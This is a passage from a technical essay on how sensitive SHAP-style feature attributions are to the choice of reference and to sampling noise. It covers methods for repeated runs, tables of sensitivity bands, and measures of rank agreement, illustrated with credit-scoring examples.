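Sampling noise comes from more than the random choice of rows. With more than a handful of features, the software also has to sample coalitions, or the orders in which it adds features. Covert and Lee studied this part of the error by explaining one prediction from a census income model 250 times, and found that nearly all of KernelSHAP's error was random scatter between runs rather than systematic bias. For a variant of the method that is easier to analyse, they proved that the variance is inversely proportional to the number of sampled coalitions, so halving the typical error takes four times as many.

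They also found that pairing each sampled coalition with its opposite, which contains exactly the features the first leaves out, improves the estimates with little extra computation. Jullum and colleagues report experiments in which this pairing, combined with corrected regression weights, matched standard KernelSHAP using 5 to 50 per cent of the coalitions.

An analyst who looks only at the spread of single-reference scores can mistake coalition noise for reference sensitivity. Suppose we save time in the hiring example by trying just one random order of features for each reference. Lifting then scores either 0 or 1 against the woman who does not lift well, depending on the order, although the exact score is 0.5. The average over many references is still 0.45, but the standard deviation rises from 0.47 to 0.50. The increase is small because there are only two features. Merrick and Taly show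 that their confidence interval remains valid here because it covers both sources of noise. But the spread across references no longer measures reference sensitivity alone, since part of it comes from the random orders.

With few features, the analyst can remove coalition noise by evaluating every coalition (1,024 for ten features). For tree-based models, Chen and colleagues list a version of TreeSHAP that computes exact marginal scores for a given background, so only the choice of background rows remains random. Integrated Gradients with a single fixed reference has no sampling noise, but the analyst still needs to check the approximation of the integral.

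Some software stops sampling automatically. *SIM-Shapley* (2025) stops when the largest standard error is small compared with the difference between the highest and lowest scores. The shapr package draws coalitions in batches and estimates the remaining error with a bootstrap, resampling the coalitions already drawn and recalculating the scores.

A rule of this kind works better for a single explanation than for a comparison. An error of 1 per cent of the span may be harmless in a bar chart but still exceed the change in a minor feature's attribution between two references. Two entries may also stop at different numbers of coalitions. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) avoids this in its experiments by setting shapr's convergence tolerance to zero and capping the number of coalitions, so that every run reaches the cap.

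### Repeating runs and comparing references

The comparison itself takes five steps:

1. Fix the model, the input and the number of rows and coalitions, and use the same numbers for every entry where possible.
2. Explain the input several times against each entry, with newly drawn rows and coalitions each time. Within one round, use the same coalitions for all the entries, so that some of the coalition noise cancels when their scores are subtracted.
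3. Record how much each feature's score varies between runs against the same entry. This is the sampling noise.
4. Subtract the scores of one entry from those of another, round by round. The average of these differences estimates the effect of changing the reference, and their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of rounds is its standard error.
5. If the standard error is not small beside the difference, increase the number of rows or coalitions and start again.

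The number of references needed depends on the size of the difference the analyst wants to detect. In the hiring example, the score for being male is 0.05 with KernelSHAP's weights and 0.375 with IME's. With 100 random references for each, the standard error of the difference is about 0.04, far below the difference of 0.325. The scores for lifting under KernelSHAP and QII differ by only 0.025, and with 100 references each, the standard error of that difference is about 0.07, so one pair of runs could easily show the wrong sign. With 10,000 references each, the standard error falls to about 0.007. To reduce it to a tenth of the difference, the analyst would need more than 70,000 references each.

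Sometimes the true difference is zero, and no number of samples will make the noise small relative to it. The analyst should decide beforehand on the smallest difference that would matter to a reader, keep sampling until the standard error is well below that threshold, and report that any remaining difference is probably smaller than the threshold.

Entries without randomness, such as an all-zero reference with every coalition evaluated, need only one run. For sampled backgrounds, the standard deviation of the stored single-reference scores gives the noise from the choice of rows, so repeated runs are needed only to measure the noise from sampling coalitions or from a generative model that fills in the features.

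*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight definitions of the Shapley value, including ones that use a zero reference, an average reference, marginal draws and conditional draws. Existing programs compute different definitions with different algorithms, so a difference between their scores could come from the definition or from the algorithm's noise. To avoid this, the researchers trained networks of the same kind to produce the scores for each definition directly, and checked the results against KernelSHAP runs with many samples.

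They conclude that the differences they observed come from the definitions and not from approximation. Their checks support this better for some definitions than for others. The network's top feature agreed with the long KernelSHAP run 90 per cent of the time for the zero reference, 63 per cent for conditional draws, and 53 per cent for references found by a counterfactual search. The errors evidently differed even under identical computing conditions, so an analyst needs to measure the noise for each entry separately.

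### What repeated runs show on real data

Hwang and colleagues (2026) used two random seeds in their study of SHAP, one for training the model and one for choosing the background rows. For each seed, they did five runs with the other seed held fixed and compared all ten pairs of runs for every input. Since all the randomly drawn backgrounds come from the same training data, varying the background seed measures the noise that a difference between references has to exceed.

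That noise was large at common settings. On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 loan records with ten features, they explained a neural network's predictions against 100 random training rows. In 49 per cent of the pairs, the two runs gave different sets of top three features. With 1,600 rows, the figure was still 19 per cent. The coalition budget of 1,024 covers every subset of ten features, so the disagreement probably came from the choice of rows.

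Two smaller datasets help to separate the sources of noise. When Hwang and colleagues used all the training rows as background, every run had the same references. On a diabetes dataset with eight features, where the budget again covered every coalition, the disagreement between runs fell to roughly zero. On German Credit, with 16 features and more than 65,000 possible coalitions, the top three still differed in about 9 to 13 per cent of the pairs for the neural networks. There were no more rows to add, so the remaining variation probably comes from the sampled coalitions.

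Setting a seed may not control every random draw. Hwang and colleagues found that KernelSHAP's coalition seed had no effect when the program sampled coalitions, so they do not attribute all the variation between their runs to the background. An analyst can test a seed by running the same explanation twice with it and checking that the scores are identical.

Conditional scores need repeated runs too. On the diabetes data, the researchers explained two neural networks five times with each kind of score. With conditional scores, the leading feature changed at least once for 10 per cent of patients on one network and 13 per cent on the other, compared with 14 and 16 per cent with marginal scores. The two estimators used different sampling budgets, so these results don't show that conditioning itself makes scores steadier.

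Low noise is not enough, as k-means backgrounds show. The SHAP documentation suggests a k-means summary or a single reference value for larger problems, and Chen and colleagues recommended clustering so that a small background covers the data better. Using k-means makes repeated runs more alike, but Hwang and colleagues found that it often changes the top features. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three differed from the full-data result in 89 per cent of comparisons with k-means, but in only 6 per cent with the same number of random rows.

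The cluster centres are probably the reason. Hwang and colleagues' software rounds each coordinate of a centre to a value that occurs in the data, but the combination may not match any real borrower. The results for neural networks were similar but less conclusive, because some of the sampled and full-data runs also differed in the model output that the scores added up to, which did not happen with the decision tree.

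An analyst who only repeated the k-means run would see almost no variation and might mistake the scores for those from the full data. If the reference set contains both backgrounds, the comparison shows little noise within each and a large difference between them. Grouping the single-reference scores after the calculation, as Merrick and Taly did with the bicycle rentals, avoids the problem because it keeps every real row in the average.

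### The computing cost

The number of predictions grows with the product of coalitions and background rows. With 1,024 coalitions and 100 rows, one explanation needs about 100,000 predictions. Hwang and colleagues report that 9,000 such explanations on Give Me Some Credit took about 24 hours on one Nvidia L40S GPU. Five runs took five times as long, so comparing four backgrounds with five runs each would take about 20 days.

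At 24 hours for 9,000 explanations, each explanation takes about ten seconds, so testing a single applicant against four backgrounds with five runs each would take a little over three minutes. With 1,600 rows in each background, the test would take just under an hour if the time grows in proportion to the rows. An organisation that has to justify one contested decision can run this test, but one that attaches an explanation to every decision would probably have to test a sample of them.

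Software defaults encourage smaller backgrounds. Merrick and Taly noted in 2019 that the official KernelSHAP program displayed a warning when given more than 100 references. The SHAP documentation for tree models describes 100 to 1,000 random rows as a good background size and notes that running time grows linearly with the number of rows. Backgrounds of these sizes keep the running time manageable, but the noise may still be too large for a particular comparison.

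## Reporting a range for each feature

When the runs finish, the analyst has a score for every feature against every reference. Readers can't easily compare a dozen bar charts, but publishing only the main one would hide the differences. A table with one row per feature avoids both problems. Each row gives the feature's main score, its lowest and highest scores across the reference set, its range of ranks, whether its sign holds, and how often it enters the top-k set. The lowest and highest scores are the ends of the *sensitivity band*:

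$$B_i = \left[\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \phi_i(x; r),\ \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \phi_i(x; r)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the reference set, and each $r$ is one entry in it, meaning a reference together with its completion operator.

### Applicant 187

Hwang and colleagues print a table much like this for applicant 187 in the German Credit data, the rejected applicant whose two explanations had no top feature in common. The model puts the probability that this person is a bad credit risk at 0.94. The researchers ran KernelSHAP five times, each time with 100 newly drawn training rows as background. Four of the six features in their table are:

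| Feature | Median score | Range of scores | Range of ranks | Runs in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings status | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3–11 | 3 of 5 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 | 1 of 5 |

Credit amount ranks first in one run and sixth in another, and its highest score is almost five times its lowest. Hwang and colleagues count a feature as part of a "stable core" if it ranks in the top three in at least four of the five runs, a rule they call illustrative. No feature meets it for this applicant, but this is an unusually bad case, since the median applicant in the data has a stable core of three features.

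The range needs to be read with the other columns, because on its own it makes existing credits look about as important as credit amount. The median for existing credits equals its minimum, so at least three of the five runs scored it at about 0.004, and it reached the top three only once. All the ranges lie above zero, so the attributions for these features stayed positive even though their order changed.

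These ranges show only sampling noise, because all five runs use the same kind of reference, a random sample of the training data. They are not sensitivity bands. If the attribution for credit amount can move from 0.018 to 0.088 through sampling alone, a difference of that size between one run against accepted applicants and one run against all applicants is not evidence of reference sensitivity. A table that compares references should report averages over repeated runs, with their standard errors.

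### The same table with named references

The four-feature model is an example with no sampling noise. Suppose it returns a risk score for loan applicants, and each feature is measured as a difference from its average, so (0, 0, 0, 0) is the average applicant. The input (3, 4, 1, 6) is a rejected applicant with a score of 9.4. The main reference, (2.5, 1, 3, 2), is the average accepted applicant. A third reference, (2.2, 2, 1.8, 5), is the accepted applicant most like the rejected one.

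| Feature | Average accepted (main) | Most similar accepted | Average of all | Band | Ranks | Sign | Top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1.6 | 6 | 1 to 6 | 1–4 | + | 1 of 3 |
| b | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 to 4 | 2 | + | 3 of 3 |
| c | 6 | 2.4 | −3 | −3 to 6 | 1–3 | changes | 2 of 3 |
| d | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.4 to 2.4 | 3–4 | + | 0 of 3 |
| Sum of scores | 11.6 | 6.4 | 9.4 | | | | |
| Reference prediction | −2.2 | 3 | 0 | | | | |

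A table can show every score when there are three references. When there are twenty, it can give the main score along with the lowest and highest scores and the reference that produced each, for example "−3 (average of all) to 6 (average accepted)". The full set of scores can go in a data file.

The main score should come from a single reference that the analyst chose in advance, not from a median across references. A median works for applicant 187 because all five runs estimate the same quantity. Here the medians would be 1.6, 3, 2.4 and 1.6. Their sum, 8.6, matches none of the three totals, so the medians are not a breakdown of any of them.

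The two accepted references belong to the same contrast, and the attributions are much more stable within it. All four features keep their signs, and *c* ranks first and *b* second under both references. The sign of *c* changes only when the comparison is with all applicants. It therefore helps to report a range for each contrast as well as the overall range. For *c*, the range among accepted applicants is 2.4 to 6.

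A chart can show the same information with a bar for each main score, a thin line for the band and a labelled dot for each reference. The dots are worth including because they show gaps that a plain line would hide. For example, no reference in the set gives *c* a score between −3 and 2.4. Many readers will take the thin lines for error bars, so the caption should say that they show the range over the listed references.

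### How a band can mislead

Different features can reach the ends of their bands at different references. In the example, the lowest score for *a* comes from the average accepted applicant, the lowest for *b* and *d* from the most similar one, and the lowest for *c* from the average of all applicants. The four lower ends sum to 0.4 and the four upper ends to 18.4, while the actual totals range from 6.4 to 11.6. No single reference produces all four lower ends or all four upper ends, so a reader cannot rebuild an explanation from them.

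For the same reason, overlapping bands do not show that two features can swap places. The bands of *b* and *d* overlap between 2 and 2.4, yet *b* beats *d* by 1.4, 1.6 and 1.6 against the three references. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, recommend comparing features by their margin, the difference between their scores under the same conditions. They work with a different kind of interval, but the advice carries over directly:

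$$\gamma_{ij}(r) = \phi_i(x; r) - \phi_j(x; r)$$

If the margin is positive for every reference, feature $i$ always scores higher than feature $j$, even if their bands overlap. To rank features by absolute score, the analyst subtracts the absolute values instead.

Adding a reference can widen a band but never narrow it, so a report with twenty references will tend to look less stable than one with five, even if the explanations are equally sensitive. Noise adds to this effect, since the expected range of draws from a normal distribution is about 2.3 standard deviations for five draws and 3.7 for twenty. Bands are comparable only when they rest on the same reference set and similar noise. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the *vibration ratio*, the largest estimate divided by the smallest, among the methods for comparing alternative analyses. This ratio has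 a further weakness, because for *c* it would be 6 divided by −3, or −2, which has no useful meaning.

A sensitivity band has no coverage probability, unlike a confidence interval, because the analyst picked the references instead of drawing them at random from a population. The top-k counts have the same limitation. Feature *c* is in the top two for two of the three references. If the analyst added two near-copies of the average accepted applicant, the count would rise to four of five, and *c* would pass the rule that every feature of applicant 187 failed, even though the model and the applicant had not changed.

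Raw scores and shares can also give different impressions. When the reference changes from the average accepted applicant to the most similar one, the score of *b* falls from 3 to 2, but its share of the total rises from 26 to 31 per cent because the total shrinks by a larger proportion. Shares also depend on how negative scores are counted. Against the average of all applicants, *b* has 43 per cent of the net total of 9.4, but if the negative score of *c* is counted at its absolute size, the total is 15.4 and the share of *b* is 26 per cent. Shares of the net total also become erratic when the reference prediction is close to the prediction being explained. A report that uses shares should define them and print the raw scores too.

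### Intervals that measure something else

Several methods attach an interval to each attribution score without changing the reference. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, do this for KernelSHAP and for LIME, a method that fits a small linear model to predictions on altered copies of the input. Both methods estimate scores by weighted regression, and Slack and colleagues turn it into a Bayesian regression:

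$$y = \phi^\top z + \varepsilon$$

Here $z$ records which features an altered copy keeps, $y$ is the model's prediction for that copy, and $\varepsilon$ is the error of the linear fit. The regression gives a *credible interval* for each score, which contains the score with, say, 95 per cent probability if the regression's assumptions hold.

In an example from the COMPAS data, the intervals overlap when the method uses 100 altered copies, so it is unclear which feature has the largest importance. With 2,000 copies, the intervals are narrow enough to show that it is being female. Slack and colleagues also prove that as the number of copies grows, the uncertainty about the scores falls to zero, while the error term converges to the bias of the linear fit.

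Because the reference stays fixed throughout, the interval for *c* in the four-feature example would narrow toward 6 against the average accepted applicant and toward −3 against the average of all applicants. A reader who saw only one of these intervals couldn't tell from it that the other reference gives a different value.

Zhu and colleagues compute intervals that show how a decision tree's SHAP scores could change if a few more training cases of unknown class arrived. A tree sends each input to a leaf and predicts the share of training cases in that leaf that belong to the target class. A leaf with 20 target cases out of 60 predicts 0.333, and one extra case would change that to 20/61 (0.328) or 21/61 (0.344), depending on its class. The tree's SHAP scores are weighted sums of its leaf values, so these changes give a range for each score. The user chooses the total number of extra cases,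 and the program either finds the worst way to distribute them among the leaves or averages over random distributions.

They apply this to a tree that predicts diabetes, with two extra cases. For a patient with a negative prediction, plasma glucose has a score of size 0.137, with a worst-case interval of 0.133 to 0.141. Body mass index has a score of 0.130, with an interval of 0.122 to 0.135, and age has 0.059, with an interval of 0.053 to 0.073. The researchers conclude that glucose and body mass index are the two leading features, but that either could come first. There is good evidence that these two features lead, since both their intervals lie well above that of age. But the overlap between their intervals is not enough to show that either could come first, as Zhu and colleagues' discussion of margins implies.

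Their vocabulary is also useful for references. One feature *dominates* another if it scores higher throughout, two features are *incomparable* if their order is unclear, and a *robust top-k* set stays ahead of all other features even if the order inside it is unclear. But their method keeps the background data and the rule for missing features fixed, so a glucose interval only 0.008 wide doesn't show what the score would be against a different group of patients.

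### Specification curves for large reference sets

With ten references, three completion operators and two ways of grouping correlated features, an analyst has 60 results for each feature. Social scientists face a similar problem in *multiverse analysis*, where they repeat a study under every defensible combination of choices about data and methods. They often display the results as a *specification curve*. The upper panel sorts the results from lowest to highest, and the lower panel marks the choices behind each one. Linde, Sun and colleagues use one to re-examine a study of trade with China and news coverage of China. All 144 combinations gave a positive estimate, although some of the 95 per cent intervals included zero.

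There seems to be no published specification curve for feature attributions, but one would be straightforward to draw. The upper panel would show one feature's scores in sorted order, and the rows beneath would mark the reference, the completion operator and any other setting behind each score. An explanation has many features, however, and if each feature's scores are sorted separately, the same horizontal position stands for a different reference in each panel, the same difficulty readers have with the ends of separate bands. Sorting every panel by one feature's scores would keep the references aligned.

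Even a single curve can be hard to read. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, redraw a well-known analysis of whether hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. They find it hard to match results with choices at 144 combinations and nearly impossible at all 1,728, of which the original article showed only 250. A plot of the distribution of results stays readable with any number of combinations, but it omits the choices and encourages what Hall and colleagues call an "illusion of probability", in which the most frequent result looks like the most likely one. Krähmer and Young (2026), in *Visualizing vastness*, propose showing the distribution above a heat map of the choices. Linde, Sun and Chan object that this display encourages the same illusion and gives the most space to the choice with the most options, even if that choice barely affects the results.

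*IPMAN* instead uses a regression tree. It splits the results by whichever choice best separates high from low values, repeats this within each group, and then prunes the splits that explain little. Every result still appears as a dot. Applied to the three scores of *c*, the first split would separate the average of all applicants from the two accepted references, which is the difference a reader needs to see. The tree can also reveal noise. One study in the paper ran every combination three times with different random seeds, and the full tree explained only 58 per cent of the variation, so the seeds had a large effect. Because pruning hides some choices and its cut-off is a judgement, the full list of references should appear next to the tree.

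Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman (2026), in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, argue that a multiverse does not persuade when researchers disagree about what belongs in it, and does not support inference when its analyses answer different questions. They cite two teams who drew specification curves from the same data on teenagers and digital technology. One found only small associations with well-being, and the other found a substantial negative association between social media use and well-being among girls. Saraceno and Calcagnì (2026), in *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, also require all the analyses to estimate the same quantity. Otherwise, differences between the results may reflect a change in the quantity being estimated.

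Attributions against different references fail this requirement by design. Researchers therefore can't average the curve or test it as a whole, though some specification-curve studies do, but they can still use it to find the references that change a conclusion. Rohrer and colleagues consider a mix of targets acceptable when criticising a claim, provided that researchers might plausibly have chosen any of them. Drawing a separate curve for each contrast keeps the targets more similar.

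*Making Uncertainty Visible* recommends testing a small set of important combinations, registered in advance, when a full multiverse would require too many resources. It also recommends reporting the combinations that fail to run. In an attribution report, a combination might fail because its conditional reference matches too few rows to give a usable average. Leaving it out without saying so would make the set look more complete than it is.

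### What a report may claim

The table with named references supports different claims depending on what holds across the list:

| Result | Permitted claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The sign holds | The direction, relative to the listed references | "*b* raised the risk score relative to all three references" |
| The sign changes | A direction for each named comparison | "*c* raised the score relative to accepted applicants and lowered it relative to the average applicant" |
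| The order of two features holds | The order, across the listed references | "*b* scored higher than *d* in every comparison" |
| The order changes | The comparisons in which each leads | "*a* scored higher than *b* only in comparison with all applicants" |
| Top-k membership holds | Membership, across the listed references | "*b* had one of the two largest scores in every comparison" |
| Top-k membership changes | A count, with the references named | "*c* was in the top two for both accepted references but not for the average applicant" |

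These rules apply only after the analyst has dealt with sampling noise. If a score is positive in one comparison and within its margin of error of zero in another, its sign in the second is undetermined, so the analyst can't conclude that the sign changed. For applicant 187, the five runs are too noisy to justify naming any three features as the main reasons in the explanation. Larger samples might help, but naming the reference more carefully wouldn't.

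A claim that holds for every reference on the list may fail for others. The attribution to *b* is positive for all three references, but it would be negative for any reference with a *b* above 4. A report that calls a result "robust" or "stable" should therefore list the references used. A positive attribution to *c* against accepted applicants also doesn't make *c* a risk factor, since the model's risk score falls as *c* rises.

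An organisation can still give this applicant two main reasons if it has to. If the applicant asked why others were accepted, the two accepted applicants are the relevant references, and *c* ranks first and *b* second against both. The organisation can name these features in its letter as long as it also states that the comparison is with accepted applicants.

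## Reporting how far the rankings agree

A table of ranges works for a single explanation. An analyst who checks hundreds of explanations, or compares one explanation across twenty references, also needs a measure of how similarly two attributions rank the features. Several such measures exist, and the same pair of attributions can look fairly similar on one and nearly reversed on another.

### Five measures on one pair of attributions

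The four-feature model's scores for *a, b, c, d* were 6, 4, −3 and 2.4 against the zero reference, and 1, 3, 6 and 1.6 against the reference (2.5, 1, 3, 2). Ranking by absolute score gives the order *a, b, c, d* for the zero reference and *c, b, d, a* for the other.

Spearman's correlation uses the difference $\delta_i$ between the two ranks of each feature, where $n$ is the number of features:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

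The differences are 3, 0, 2 and 1, so their squares sum to 14 and the correlation is −0.4. Squaring gives large changes in rank extra weight, so the fall of *a* from first to last accounts for 9 of the 14.

Kendall's correlation looks at every pair of features and counts the pairs that keep their order ($C$) and the pairs that reverse it ($D$):

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Only two of the six pairs keep their order (*b* above *d*, and *c* above *d*), so the correlation is (2 − 4)/6, or −0.33. *Signal and Noise* (2025) points out that this equals twice the share of agreeing pairs, minus one. Many readers will find "one third of the pairs agree" easier to understand than "−0.33".

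The Jaccard overlap compares the two top-k sets, $A_k$ and $B_k$:

$$J_k = \frac{|A_k \cap B_k|}{|A_k \cup B_k|}$$

The top-two sets are {*a, b*} and {*b, c*}. They have one feature in common out of three, so the overlap is one third.

Rank-biased overlap compares the top one, the top two, the top three and so on, and gives the early comparisons more weight. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, designed it for search results, where two lists may have only some items in common. For two complete lists of the same features, Hwang and colleagues use this version:

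$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} p^{\ell-1} O_\ell + p^n$$

Here $O_\ell$ is the number of features common to both top-$\ell$ sets, divided by $\ell$, and the persistence $p$ is a setting between 0 and 1. A small $p$ puts nearly all the weight on the top of the list. In the example, $O_\ell$ is 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 1 for $\ell$ = 1 to 4. Hwang and colleagues set $p$ to $1 - 1/n$, which is 0.75 for four features and gives an overlap of 0.61. The same two lists score 0.33 with $p$ at 0.5 and 0.83 with $p$ at 0.9, so a rank-biased overlap is hard to interpret unless $p$ is reported with it.

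Sign agreement is the share of features whose scores have the same sign in both attributions. Here it is three out of four, because only *c* changes sign.

| Measure | Example | Average for two random orders | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman | −0.4 | 0 | Size of scores; whether a swap is near the top or the bottom |
| Kendall | −0.33 | 0 | The same |
| Top-two Jaccard | 0.33 | 0.39 | Order within the set; everything outside it |
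| Rank-biased overlap, *p* = 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.68 | Size of scores |
| Sign agreement | 0.75 | Depends on the mix of signs | Order; size of scores |

An overlap of 0.61 is below the average for two random orders of four features, although it sounds like moderate agreement. Even a complete reversal would score 0.52, because both lists contain the same four features and so the deeper comparisons must match. The number of features also affects the correlations. Swapping two neighbours in the order lowers Spearman's correlation by 0.2 with four features but by only 0.012 with ten.

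The first four measures also ignore signs when the analyst ranks by absolute score. Ranking by signed score instead puts *c* last against the zero reference and first against the other, and Spearman's correlation drops from −0.4 to −0.8. Both rankings are valid, but absolute scores show which features mattered most, while signed scores show which raised the prediction most, so the analyst has to name the one used in the report.

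### What practitioners look at

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies about when they would say that two explanations disagree. Twenty-one (84 per cent) cited a difference in the set of top features, usually the top five to ten. Nineteen (76 per cent) cited a difference in sign, 18 (72 per cent) a difference in the order of the top features, and 16 (64 per cent) a difference in the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score.

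The researchers built six measures from these answers. *Feature agreement* is the number of features common to both top-k sets, divided by k. *Rank agreement* counts only the common features that have the same position, *sign agreement* only those with the same sign, and *signed rank agreement* only those that match in both position and sign. The other two measures are Spearman's correlation and the share of feature pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, each computed on features the user selects.

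With k at 2, the first four measures all equal one half in the four-feature example, because *b* is the only common feature and keeps its rank and sign. The Jaccard overlap of the same two sets was one third, so a reader can't tell which formula was used if a report gives only "top-two overlap". This version of sign agreement also misses the sign change of *c*, since *c* is in only one of the top-two sets. Because it divides by k, it also falls when the sets differ, even if no sign changes. Counting sign changes over all the features, as in the table, avoids both problems, but a change from 0.001 to −0.001 then counts as much as one from 6 to −3, so an analyst should leave out scores that are within their sampling noise of zero.

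Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to six explanation methods. On a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, feature agreement and pairwise agreement tended to be somewhat higher than the other measures. Feature agreement was higher partly because they compared the top five of only seven features. Any two such sets share at least three features, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6, and it averages 0.71 for random rankings.

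Their study compared methods, not references, so its low values do not estimate reference sensitivity. Sarpong and Commey point out that the methods disagree partly because they compute different quantities. In the COMPAS results, plain slopes agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages slopes over noisy copies of the input. Slope times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but agreement between the two groups was poor. Only the methods in the second group multiply slopes by a distance from a reference.

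When one method is run against two references, its scores are in the same units, so a report can compare their sizes as well as their order. Of the 25 interviewees, 24 said they would not compare the sizes of scores from different methods, because LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP divides up a probability. That objection applies much less when the method stays the same.

### Near-ties, long tails and exact ties

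Rankings discard the gaps between scores, so a small change in score near the cut-off can reduce the overlap as much as a large one. For applicant 187, the rejected applicant in the German Credit data, the four highest median scores are 0.055, 0.050, 0.042 and 0.038. A change of little more than 0.004 would swap the third and fourth features, and the top-three Jaccard overlap would fall from 1 to 0.5. It would also fall to 0.5 if a feature with a score near zero rose to third place instead.

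Hwang and colleagues measured how much the result depends on k, the number of top features compared. They explained a neural network's predictions on German Credit repeatedly and averaged the results over four ways of choosing the background. The top-two set differed between runs in 14 per cent of comparisons, the top three in 26 per cent, the top four in 36 per cent and the top five in 46 per cent. An analyst who picks k after seeing the results can therefore change the apparent instability more than threefold. How often the leading feature changes is also a useful check. With random backgrounds, it changed in 43 per cent of comparisons on Give Me Some Credit but in only 4 per cent on German Credit, where most of the movement was further down the list.

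Many small scores distort correlations over the whole list. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, made up two explanations of why a model rated the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great" as positive. Both give "great" the highest score (1.00 and 0.80), but they rank the other six words, which score 0.01 to 0.06, in opposite orders. Kendall's correlation is −0.43, because the explanations disagree on the order of all 15 pairs of unimportant words and agree only on the six pairs that include "great". Rank-biased overlap with $p$ at $1 - 1/n$ is 0.76.

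Jukić and colleagues recommend Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves and is 0.99 here. In their tests on two text classifiers and four datasets, Pearson's correlation between methods was consistently higher than Kendall's. For example, it was 0.94 instead of 0.68 for two closely related methods on film reviews. A higher number is not in itself evidence of a better measure, and Pearson's correlation has problems of its own:

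- A single large score can determine it, whatever the other features do.
- Adding a constant to every score leaves it unchanged. The scores (1, 2, 3) and (−3, −2, −1) correlate perfectly although every sign is different.
- It is unstable when the scores are nearly equal, as *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (2022) points out. For instance, (0.101, 0.100, 0.099) and (0.099, 0.100, 0.101) have a correlation of −1.

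Another way to handle the tail is to treat all features below the cut-off as tied. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) gives every feature outside the top k the same average rank, $(n + k + 1)/2$, and adds up the absolute differences in rank. In the four-feature example with k at 2, the tied rank is 3.5 and the differences sum to 5, compared with 8 when the two top-two sets share no features. Reordering the tail no longer changes the result, but features can still move across the cut-off.

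Exact ties are common when an explanation is sparse. Hwang and colleagues explained a model of heart-rhythm data with 278 features, and their software kept ten scores per explanation and set the other 268 to zero. If two such explanations share no non-zero features and the software orders tied features by column number, the 258 features that are zero in both keep the same order, and Kendall's correlation is about 0.86.

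Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, found the same inflation when they broke ties between search results by document number. Breaking ties at random avoids the inflation but adds noise. A corrected version of Kendall's correlation, called tau-b, leaves tied pairs out of the count and adjusts the denominator. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) prints the formula:

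$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + T_1)(C + D + T_2)}}$$

$T_1$ is the number of pairs tied only in the first attribution, and $T_2$ is the number tied only in the second. For the two sparse explanations, tau-b is −0.04, which is a much better description of two lists that share no features. Corsi and Urbano provide similar corrections for rank-biased overlap.

### How much disagreement is a lot?

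A top-three overlap of 0.5 is hard to judge without a benchmark. Hwang and colleagues created two, one for the order of the features and one for the size of the scores, by simulating explanations that differ at random.

They drew the order from the Mallows model, which scatters rankings around a shared central ranking. The probability of a ranking is proportional to $q^m$, where $m is the number of pairs of items it orders differently from the central ranking. With $q$ at 0.4, each additional reversed pair makes a ranking 0.4 times as likely. They measured the distance between two rankings as one minus their Jaccard overlap or one minus their rank-biased overlap. For each of three values of $q$ (0.3, 0.4 and 0.5), they drew 20,000 pairs of rankings and calculated the average distance between the two rankings in a pair. They used the lowest of the three averages as the threshold.

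For the sizes, they used a Dirichlet distribution, which splits a fixed total at random. The total $T$ is 0.4, roughly the average in their data, and a leading group of $r$ features receives a share $s$ of it on average. A larger $\kappa$ makes the splits more alike. The expected squared Euclidean distance between two random splits is:

$$\frac{2T^2}{\kappa+1}\left(1 - \frac{s^2}{r} - \frac{(1-s)^2}{n-r}\right)$$

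They tried values of $s$ from 0.6 to 0.8 and of $\kappa$ from 5 to 15, again took the lowest result, and used its square root as the threshold.

They then applied the thresholds to their repeated KernelSHAP runs with 100 background rows. The Euclidean distance between two runs exceeded its threshold in about 0 per cent of comparisons on every dataset. For one type of neural network, the difference between the top-three sets exceeded its threshold in 24 per cent of comparisons on the ACS Income data, 28 per cent on German Credit, 30 per cent on the diabetes data and 49 per cent on Give Me Some Credit. They conclude that distances between scores can make explanations look stable even when their top features change.

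The finding is important for anyone who reports only a distance, but the Jaccard threshold is much easier to exceed than the Euclidean one. With three features in each set, the smallest possible change gives a Jaccard distance of 0.5. This is above the German Credit threshold of 0.298, so the 49 per cent is the share of comparisons in which the top three differed at all. For the ten features of Give Me Some Credit, the formula gives a Euclidean threshold of about 0.125, but scores from 100 random rows were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from those for the full background. The fixed total of 0.4 is probably too large for this dataset, because only 6.7 per cent of its borrowers default and most predictions leave little to divide among the features.

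The thresholds are also not significance tests, as Hwang and colleagues say. A significance test would use a cut-off that random variation rarely exceeds, such as 5 per cent of the time, while these thresholds are averages that random variation routinely exceeds. The Mallows formula implies that two simulated rankings with $q$ at 0.3 have different top-three sets about 57 per cent of the time. All four observed rates are lower, so on average the top three features in these explanations changed less often than under the mildest simulated noise. The researchers also chose the range of $q$ to match the variation they had observed. The ten comparisons among five runs are not independent, because each run appears in four of them.

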